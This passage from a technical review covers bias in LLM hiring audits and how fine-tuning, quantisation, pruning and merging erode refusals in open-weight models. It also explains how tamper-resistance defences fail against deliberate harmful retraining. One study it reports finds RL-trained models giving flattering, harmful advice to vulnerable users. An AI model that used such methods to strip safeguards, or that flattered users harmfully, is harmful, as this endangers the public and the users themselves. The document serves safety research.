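The age of the model is one reason for the disagreement. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 chat models the same 24,024 pairs of applications. Each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applications with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

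Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment first overcorrected the bias in pretraining data and later moved towards neutrality. Wang and colleagues' matched pairs partly support this, since alignment raised the weights for women and Black candidates. But the base models in those pairs didn't favour White men to begin with. Gao and colleagues also have only one model from 2023. The Gemma model that Nguyen and Tan tested, from 2024, favoured White applicants too.

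The way a CV reveals race can matter even more. In Nguyen and Tan's main test, names signalled race, and Gemma accepted White applicants most often. When the researchers stated race outright, Gemma accepted 19% of White applicants, 57% of Black applicants and 71% of Latino applicants. Alignment training may have changed how the model responds to explicit mentions of race more than how it responds to names, but this is untested because the study didn't include a base model. Wang and colleagues used explicit labels throughout, so their results might not hold for CVs where only the name signals race.

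The CV and the instructions also affect the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless copies. Adding a name, whether male or female, lowered one Gemini model's rating of an underqualified candidate and raised a Claude model's rating of a well-qualified one. Karvonen and Marks created large gaps just by adding company details. An audit result therefore applies to the model, prompt and kind of CV tested, and an employer can't assume that even its direction will hold elsewhere.

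### Small differences at a strict cut-off

The effect of a given bias also depends on how many people the employer selects. Suppose two equally qualified groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but bias in the model makes one group's average 0.1 standard deviations higher. Everyone above a common cut-off gets an interview.

| Lower-scoring group selected | Higher-scoring group selected | Relative difference | Gap in percentage points |
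|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 8% more | 4.0 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 19% more | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.30% | 30% more | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.139% | 39% more | 0.04 |

The relative difference grows because a normal distribution thins out faster and faster towards the top. At a score $s$, measured in standard deviations above the lower group's average, a shift of $\delta$ makes members of the favoured group $e^{\delta s - \delta^2/2}$ times as common as members of the other group. With $\delta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 1.00 at the lower group's average and 1.26 at the cut-off for the top 1%, which is as selective as a search that returns five CVs out of 500.

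An audit that reports only percentage points would show the bias shrinking as the cut-off rises. A difference in spread is even easier to miss. If two groups have the same average but one group's scores are spread 10% more widely, half of each group scores above the average, yet the more varied group gets 72% more places at the 1% cut-off.

These figures depend on the normal distribution. If a model chose one person from a large pool using Wang and colleagues' formula, a woman would be 13% more likely to be chosen than an otherwise identical man, however many people applied. Auditors therefore need the actual scores near the cut-off to predict how a bias will grow.

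A very lenient test can hide a bias as well. If a model accepts 99% of one group, shifting the other group's scores by 0.1 standard deviations opens a gap of only 0.24 percentage points. Llama accepted 95% of candidates in Fuentes and Mueller's unsteered hiring test, which left little room for a difference to appear. Karvonen and Marks's instruction to accept only the top 10% may have exposed existing differences by making the test stricter, as well as changing how the models judged candidates. Testing at the selection rate an employer will use avoids both problems.

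## How ordinary modifications of open weights affect alignment

People who download an open-weight chat model usually change it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as teaching it a company's product names or fitting it onto a laptop. They still read its written answers, so the main difference from the developer's tests is the weights. Five kinds of change are common.

| Change | What it alters | What it aims to preserve |
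|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, or a small adapter added to them | Nothing directly: training only makes the new answers more likely |
| Quantisation | Every weight, by rounding | The weights' values or, in some methods, each layer's output on sample texts |
| Pruning | Some weights, by setting them to zero | Usually the same as quantisation |
| Merging | Every weight, by averaging several models | The skills of the original models |
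| Distillation | A student model, by training it on a teacher's outputs | The teacher's outputs on the chosen prompts |

A small KL divergence from the original model over whole responses would limit how much refusals can change. But none of these methods controls that divergence on dangerous requests unless the builder includes such requests.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. As Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, recount, the training data included Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. (The same first author later led the work on the first few tokens.)

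Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the effect on newer models. They fine-tuned two chat models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either training all the weights or using LoRA, a common kind of adapter. They then used GPT-4o mini to judge the models' answers to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, followed by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

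| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: unsafe | MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: unsafe | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Llama lost almost a third of its margin over random guessing after 100 examples and nearly all of it after 5,000. Guo and colleagues understate this damage when they emphasise that safety fell much more than general ability. Two other results show more clearly that a model can become less likely to refuse while keeping most of its knowledge. Qwen's unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64% after 100 examples, but its MMLU score fell by less than five points. Llama with an adapter trained on 5,000 examples gave unsafe answers 45% of the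 time and lost only three points on MMLU.

One reason is that the two tests measure different outputs. The software that Guo and colleagues used for MMLU normally compares the probabilities of the answer options, while whether a model refuses depends mostly on how its written reply begins. Alpaca's examples nearly always begin by answering the request, so training on them can make such openings more likely for all requests without changing which MMLU option the model gives the highest probability.

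Guo and colleagues gave some models extra safety training on 256 examples, after which the models gave no unsafe answers on the test. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised Llama's rate of unsafe answers to 85.7%, higher than without the extra safety training. With an adapter, the rate rose to 24.5%, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary chat model. A developer's reported failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will withstand later training.

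Harmless fine-tuning can also break separate safety classifiers, which companies use to check a chat model's inputs and outputs. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that the refusal rate of one classifier, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to zero. All its outputs became ambiguous, so it no longer gave usable verdicts. An operator would probably notice this sooner than confident approvals of harmful text.

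### Rounding

Quantisation replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest value on a coarse grid:

$$\hat w = s\cdot\text{round}(w/s)$$

With a step $s$ of 0.02, rounding changes a weight of 0.047 to 0.04. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values within each group of weights that share a step. Some methods, such as GPTQ, choose the rounding so that each layer's output on a set of sample texts changes as little as possible. If those texts contain no dangerous requests, they provide no information about refusals.

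Small errors matter most when a model's top options have similar logits. Suppose that, for a borderline request, the first word of a refusal has a logit of 12.0 and "Sure" has 11.6. An error that shifts the gap by 0.5 toward "Sure" reverses the choice. If the right option in a multiple-choice question has a logit 3 higher than any other, an error of the same size doesn't change the test score.

The direction of the change is hard to predict. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that earlier work found quantisation could weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

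*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines a related technique that leaves the weights unchanged. As a model writes, it stores vectors for earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and this technique rounds those vectors. The paper compares the same models on the same 320 harmful prompts at different precisions. The first four columns of figures are refusal rates, and the last is the share of the original refusals that disappeared at 4 bits.

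| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Refusals lost at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% | 20.2% |

The overall refusal rate hides many of the changes. When quantised to 4 bits, Mistral stopped refusing 23 of the 114 prompts it had refused before but began refusing 16 others, so the total fell by only seven. At 3 bits, Llama refused more prompts overall, even though it stopped refusing 25 of the 209 it had refused originally. Someone checking a quantised model should therefore compare its answers with the original model's, prompt by prompt. If the software samples at random, running the unmodified model twice would show how many answers change by chance.

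At 2 bits, refusals collapsed in all four models. A model damaged that badly may also write nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor dangerous advice. A low refusal rate at 2 bits therefore doesn't show that a model has become more useful to someone with harmful intentions.

### Pruning, merging and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero, usually those that are small or have little effect on sample texts. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Wei and colleagues in which changing a particular 3% of the weights caused safety to collapse, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. A model's refusals can therefore depend on a small share of its weights. Ordinary pruning doesn't target those weights, so its effect on refusals depends on how many of them look unimportant on the sample texts.

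Averaging two models' weights generally doesn't average their answers, so merging doesn't guarantee how the merged model will behave. The effect on safety is still partly predictable when both models are light fine-tunes of the same aligned model. For small changes, the loss of safety is roughly proportional to the square of the distance the weights move in the directions that matter for safety. Averaging a fine-tuned model equally with its original halves that distance, which cuts the loss to about a quarter.

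The effect of merging two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights depends on whether they moved in the same direction. If one moved by 0.2 along a sensitive direction and the other by −0.2, the merged model returns to the original model's position along that direction. If both moved by 0.2, the merged model has the same loss as each of them. Because the quadratic approximation of the loss is convex, the merged model's loss can't exceed the average of the two models' losses while the approximation holds. The approximation fails for models that have moved far apart, and merging them can produce a model worse than either. These results are predictions, since the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Springer and colleagues didn't include merged models.

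A distilled student learns to refuse mainly when its teacher's outputs include refusals. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained base models on safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the models became safer. A student trained only on maths solutions sees no such examples, so it may match its teacher on maths and still answer dangerous requests that the teacher would refuse.

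### Curvature and delayed damage

Springer and colleagues ask why training on maths should affect refusals at all. They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal safe answers. If the original model is already ideal in this sense, a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ reduces this average by about

$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

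Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to a change in the weights in each direction. Measurements suggest that a few directions account for most of this sensitivity. A random change would lie almost entirely outside them. If 1,000 of a model's 3 billion directions were sensitive, about one three-millionth of the change's squared length would lie along them.

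Fine-tuning isn't random, though, and its direction changes during training. A toy model with two parameters shows the effect. Let $a$ be progress on the new task and $s$ be movement in a direction that matters for safety, and suppose that the fine-tuning loss is

$$L(a,s) = -a - c\,a\,s$$

At the start both are zero, so the gradient points only along $a$, and a check for overlap with safety would find none. As $a$ grows, the second term rewards a larger $s$. After training for a time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $ct^2/2$. If the sensitivity along $s$ is $\kappa$, the safety loss is

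$$\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2 \approx \frac{\kappa c^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time makes the loss 16 times as large. The table uses $\kappa = 100$ and $c = 0.1$. Its last column assumes that the original model always refused and that the whole loss comes from refusing less often, so the new refusal rate is $e^{-\text{loss}}$.

| Training time | Movement $s$ | Safety loss | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
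| 0.5 | 0.0125 | 0.008 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 14% |

Refusals therefore seem stable and then fail quickly, although nothing sudden happens to the weights.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this for a short period at the start of training, under three conditions: sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, training initially has almost no overlap with them, and curvature bends training towards them. (If there is overlap from the start, the loss grows with the square of training time instead.) Their proof establishes the damage only under these conditions and doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning meets them, though they describe the damage as inevitable.

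Their own measurements vary widely. They fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
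| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning on 100 maths problems made Qwen much more harmful but had almost no effect on Llama. Two of the Llama adapters scored no worse than the original model, although Springer and colleagues say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

They also calculated how much each model's weight change lay along the sensitive directions. This overlap mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones when they trained all the weights, but not clearly when they used adapters. These tests support the idea that some directions matter more for safety, but they don't measure the fourth-power growth or the curvature that is supposed to cause it. Calculating the overlap requires the changed weights, so a builder can use it as a warning only after fine-tuning the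 model.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* measures curvature more directly, in the tiny model Pythia-70M. It fine-tuned the model, then trained it on pretraining data again and tracked how the fine-tuned behaviour faded. Curvature mattered more when fine-tuning data had made up a larger share of the earlier training mix. This supports a role for curvature in forgetting but doesn't test whether harmless fine-tuning drifts towards changing safety-sensitive weights.

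### Narrow safety training and rebound

Huang and colleagues explain fragility through the model's probabilities instead. Let $S$ be the probability of a safe reply to a dangerous request. Let $q^+$ be the distribution of replies when the model does reply safely and $q^-$ the distribution when it doesn't. In the simplest version, each reply is one token and training on one prompt carries over fully to others. A small step of supervised fine-tuning towards a target distribution $p$ then changes $S$ by

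$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\Big[(q^+-q^-)\cdot p \;-\; S\,\lVert q^+\rVert^2 + (1-S)\,\lVert q^-\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Huang and colleagues call the first term in the brackets the driving force. It is positive if the training data resemble the model's safe replies more than its unsafe ones. The other two terms form the rebound force, which depends on how narrow each kind of reply is. $\lVert q^+\rVert^2$ is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten wordings.

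Suppose the model replies safely 90% of the time and its unsafe replies have ten equally likely wordings. Suppose also that the new training data are unrelated to either kind of reply, so the driving force is about zero. If the model always uses the same refusal, the bracket is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the bracket is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The model with one refusal therefore loses safety about 11 times as fast at first as the model with ten.

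To test this, Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single template to varied styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or ordinary Alpaca data. In both cases, models trained on narrower safe answers lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. This may help explain why Guo and colleagues' extra training on 256 refusals left models more fragile, though that study didn't vary the diversity of the refusals.

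The theory predicts that unsafe behaviour is just as reversible. Huang and colleagues found that models trained to misbehave improved quickly when training returned to harmless data. The simple formula doesn't explain a return to the base model in particular, because it has no term for the base model. Under the formula, $S$ moves towards a level set by how narrow the two kinds of reply are. In the example with ten wordings each, that level is 50%.

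Huang and colleagues' experiments used supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and their theory assumes that one example's effect on another stays roughly constant. They couldn't measure the two forces in a real model, so they present the results as consistent with the theory rather than as a direct test of it. They haven't yet extended the full result to RLHF.

### Tracing the loss to training examples

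Reddy and colleagues try to find which examples do the damage. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the weights. If $g_{\text{train}}$ is that gradient and $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the corresponding one for a harmful answer, then one training step changes the harmful answer's log-probability by about

$$\eta\; g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{harm}}$$

An arithmetic problem can therefore make a harmful answer more likely even though the texts have nothing in common.

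They compared the gradients of all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, with those of a collection of unsafe answers. To reduce the computation, they compressed the gradients and used only the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers and trained three other models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated jailbreak succeeded.

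| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Reddy and colleagues describe this as a reduction of up to 22%, but that figure is relative, and Qwen's rate fell by about 11 percentage points. Scores on other tasks mostly held steady. Using a judge that looked for unsafe content to remove the same number of examples had almost no benefit, so the gradients revealed something that reading the text didn't.

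The removed data more often included failed attempts to run code, arithmetic word problems and simple coding tasks. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying immediately, but they haven't tested whether these features cause the damage.

### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations imply that harmless-looking text can weaken safety, and that the result depends on the model as well as the data. Two of them also predict that safety can fall slowly at first and then quickly. In Huang and colleagues' formula, the factor $S(1-S)$ produces this pattern, because it is 0.001 when the model is 99.9% safe but 0.09 when it is 90% safe. A sudden collapse is therefore not evidence for the fourth-power law in particular.

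These explanations differ on what would prevent the damage. The gradient method implies that removing the right examples will help. Huang and colleagues predict that more varied safety training will help, even with the same fine-tuning data. If Springer and colleagues are right, checking gradients only at the start will miss some damage, because training can turn towards sensitive directions later. In a follow-up, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues again argue that updates can pass a first-order check and still be unsafe.

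Guo and colleagues found that choosing training examples carefully can reduce the loss of safety but doesn't prevent it. Training Llama on 100 random Alpaca examples raised unsafe answers to 76%, while training it on the 100 that conflicted least with safety raised them to 53%. With a second method of choosing examples, the reduction was smaller, and for one version of the model the chosen examples did more damage than random ones. These results fit the curvature theory but don't confirm it, because the chosen examples may still have had some initial overlap with safety.

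The training method can matter more than the choice of harmless examples. Reddy and colleagues cite 2024 work by He and colleagues in which 100 random examples raised the attack success rate to 13%, compared with the 76% that Guo and colleagues found. When Guo and colleagues switched to an adapter, training on 100 examples did no damage to the two ordinary chat models.

### Whether safety is erased or masked

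Yisen Wang argues in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* that later training hides a model's safety mechanisms without deleting them. A reasoning version of Llama 3, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, answers harmful requests that the original refuses. A simple prompt partly restored the model's safety but somewhat weakened its reasoning. Pruning neurons associated with reasoning also sharply reduced the rate of harmful answers, while random pruning didn't. Wang's group then trained a small adapter to bring the model's hidden states back towards safe behaviour, using only harmful prompts and no written safe answers. He reports large safety gains with little loss of reasoning, including in financial and medical models.

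*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion by examining how small changes to a model's weights affect its loss on harmful content. This pattern stays much the same after fine-tuning, which suggests that safety behaviour has moved to less influential weights.

Guo and colleagues found that safety was easy to restore. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to zero. After training on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which requires no training, reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

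But quick recovery doesn't prove that the old alignment survived. A refusal phrase also made the Llama-2 and Gemma base models mostly refuse, though they had no alignment training to recover. Ten examples might likewise teach a base model to refuse. DeepSeek built its 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama from a base model and its 70-billion-parameter one from an instruction-tuned model. The smaller model never had Meta's alignment training, so any hidden safety mechanism in it must have come from pretraining or distillation.

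Guo and colleagues also copied hidden states from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the last layer's state at the first generated token restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result was nearly guaranteed, because only a final rescaling and the output matrix come after that state. Their readings from earlier layers are more informative. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew through the network, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger.

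Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that training can still affect a model after it has been reversed. They gave models different amounts of safety training, reversed it until the models' safety scores were close to the original level, then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time recovered faster, although all had similar scores before the second round. The same happened with misaligned behaviour, so a model that someone has apparently repaired may become misaligned again after a little harmful training. To judge that risk, a user needs to know the model's training history as well as its current test results.

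### When safety training acts as a buffer

Alignment can also resist later training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for pleasing simulated users. Half the users rewarded advice that was harmful in the long run, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers measured how much more harmfully the models behaved towards these users than towards the others.

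When the chatbot played a therapist, larger models generally behaved less harmfully (a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). Two base models of about seven billion parameters, Llama-2 and Qwen1.5, became much more harmful than chat models of the same size, so size wasn't the only factor. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, though chat models also receive other training to make them assistants.

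They attribute this to the reinforcement learning being on-policy, meaning that the model learns only from answers it writes itself. Each run produced about 1,500 answers to users who rewarded harmful advice. If the model gives such advice at a fixed rate of once in 1,000 answers, it has a 78% chance of giving it and being rewarded at least once during a run. At once in 100,000, the chance is 1.5%. Supervised fine-tuning lacks this protection because it trains the model on whatever answers the dataset contains.

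The protection depended on the situation. Larger models behaved more harmfully when they gave similar advice as a general chatbot (a correlation of +0.81 between size and harm) and when they answered political questions (+0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general chatbot step by step. Giving it the role of a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Larger models became clearly safer only when the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and stopped the users' writing style from revealing who wanted validation. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing which users will reward flattery.

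A test before training wouldn't have identified the models at risk. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable difference in how they treated the two groups, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up worse than the smallest models. Eshuijs and colleagues used only on-policy training, so their claim that other methods bypass the buffer rests on how the buffer works and on earlier studies. Their reward also let safe answers score well, for example by asking the user a question, so a reward that only harmful answers could earn would be a harder test.

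## Safeguards meant to survive deliberate modification

Anyone who has a model's weights can deliberately remove its refusals, and people regularly publish chat models changed this way. A failure rate measured on the released weights is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person could do with them.

To cover deliberate modification, a guarantee would have to hold for every model that someone could make from the released one. Write $A_B(\theta)$ for the models that an attacker could make from weights $\theta$ with a budget $B$ of data, computing power and skill. The claim becomes

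$$\max_{\theta' \in A_B(\theta)}\ \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,R(\theta', x) \text{ is bad}\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

An attacker with an unlimited budget could overwrite every parameter and train a new model, so no such claim can hold for every budget $B$. Developers can try to raise the budget an attacker needs, either by making harmful behaviour hard to train back into the model or by never teaching the model dangerous knowledge. They can also find out what a modified version could do and publish the weights only if those capabilities are tolerable.

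### Making harmful behaviour hard to retrain

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) compares the objectives of fifteen defences against harmful retraining. Each defence includes an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles harmless ones well. Each is also meant to influence what happens when an attacker later trains the model.

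Several methods rehearse the attack. During safety training, the developer copies the model, trains the copy briefly on harmful answers to get $\theta'$, and adds a penalty $C$ that depends on how the copy turned out:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \omega\, C(\theta')$$

The positive number $\omega$ sets the weight of the penalty $C$. In the Booster method, $C$ is high if one step of harmful training made the copy much better at producing harmful answers, so safety training favours weights from which an attacker makes slow progress. CTRAP uses the same form, but its penalty is low when the copy can no longer hold an ordinary conversation, so an attacker should end up with a useless model.

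Other methods don't simulate an attack. The fifteen fall into four groups:

| What safety training adds | Examples | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour after any small change to the weights or hidden states | Vaccine, VAA | Larger changes |
| Hidden states for harmful text that resemble random noise | RepNoise | Training that rebuilds the lost structure |
| A penalty computed after a short simulated attack | Booster, CTRAP | Longer attacks |
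| A link between learning harmful answers and losing general ability | SEAM, SDD | Training that breaks the link |

All of these terms belong to the developer's loss. The attacker uses a different loss, so nothing maintains the protection after release.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a defence makes each step of an attack a tenth as effective. If an undefended model starts to comply after 50 steps, the defended one starts after 500. The defence would then appear to succeed completely in a test that stops at 200 steps and to fail completely in one that runs for 1,000.

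### What happens when the attacker keeps going

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. They then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful answers for three passes through the data, once at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness at 21 points in each run, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects how useful the answers would be to someone making harmful requests. They also measured general ability, as accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

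All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with. That count means little by itself, because the smallest increase was 0.022, but the average was 0.372. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. Results on the other models varied more. These are four runs at the highest learning rate:

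| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The defences often failed or succeeded in ways their designers did not intend. CTRAP is meant to ruin a model that is attacked, but Zephyr lost only seven points of accuracy. VAA is meant to preserve refusals, but on Qwen3 general ability collapsed to roughly the level of guessing. VAA did protect Zephyr, but it sharply lowered the model's score, from 0.664 to 0.425, even before any attack.

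Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to continued training moving a model out of the region its defence protects, but they didn't measure this directly. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so some defences may have offered little protection even at the start. They also used one random seed per run, and the longer attacks repeated the same examples.

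In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) looked for the most harmful result an attacker could get. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and searched over 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. They counted only modified models that kept at least 90% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a broken model is of little use. Every model's worst case scored above 0.74 on the same harmfulness scale.

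Five of those models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing, yet average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or above. (It's doubtful how much practical help a model that weak could give.)

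Ordinary alignment training made no consistent difference. After malicious tampering, the aligned Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84. With Llama 3, the aligned models usually scored higher than the base models, apparently because they wrote better answers once they stopped refusing. Size didn't protect models either, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in a smaller experiment.

### Why a tested budget isn't a promise

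Hossain and colleagues gave two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR, a better chance by weakening the attack to at most 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. They then tuned both defences against it. Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every defended model they tried in this experiment scored at least 0.82. A developer who had run only the weak test could have reported, truthfully, that the safeguard worked. (The two attacks differ in the share of harmful data as well as in length, so the gap isn't due to training time alone.)

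The developer has to finalise the defence before release, while the attacker, who then has the weights, can decide afterwards how much to train. Simulating longer attacks during development doesn't remove this advantage, because the attacker can train for longer still. Extending an attack is also easy for someone who has already started. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues point out in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that anyone able to run 100 training steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands.

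A delay might still discourage people who would give up after an afternoon. But if one person removes the safeguard, they can upload the modified model for everyone else to download without doing any training, so the safeguard has to stop even the most persistent attacker.

Defences also tend to do worse in outside tests than their developers report. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best held for several hundred.

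Developers could report more useful results by plotting harmfulness and general ability at each attack budget instead of publishing a single number. The plot would also include an undefended model under the same attack, so readers could see how much extra work the defence imposes, though not how much work an attacker will do.

### Never teaching the dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make the attacker's job harder in a different way, by removing dangerous material before pretraining. If $D$ is the full collection of training texts and $D_h$ the part to be removed, the objective is the usual one on what remains:

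$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D \setminus D_h}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

This loss has no term for an attacker. Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing a question, but if the model never learned the facts needed to answer it, the attacker also has to supply them.

The filter targeted biology that could be relevant to weapons. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on such topics, and software checked every training text for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining texts contained too few of them to need further review. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining texts to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

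The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered and some on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every text that the word list caught, 8.4% of the pretraining collection, without using the classifier. Another filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which kept some harmless biology texts in the data.

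The standard test of this knowledge has four options per question, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. The unfiltered model scored just over 50%, so this score would hardly have distinguished knowledge from test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues therefore kept only questions that other language models couldn't guess from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model had to score each answer without seeing the others.

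The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, and scored at about chance on the second version. They substantially resisted learning the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what the post-training defences in the same study withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't give them the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those defences. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

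The attack stopped at ten thousand steps, so the test doesn't show whether the safeguard would survive a longer one. Those steps took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards, which almost any organisation could afford. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the harder part, since the collection they used and its accompanying test reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, but nobody knows how much good data an attacker would need. The filter also suited this test unusually well because its word list came from the same collection as the attack data. A developer who has to decide what counts as dangerous across all of biology has a less clearly defined target.

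The protection mostly disappears when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's hidden states for harmful text, prevented this, but no defence held once the researchers combined the abstracts with fine-tuning. As with summaries of search results, the added danger is greater if the model can combine many sources that a novice couldn't follow.

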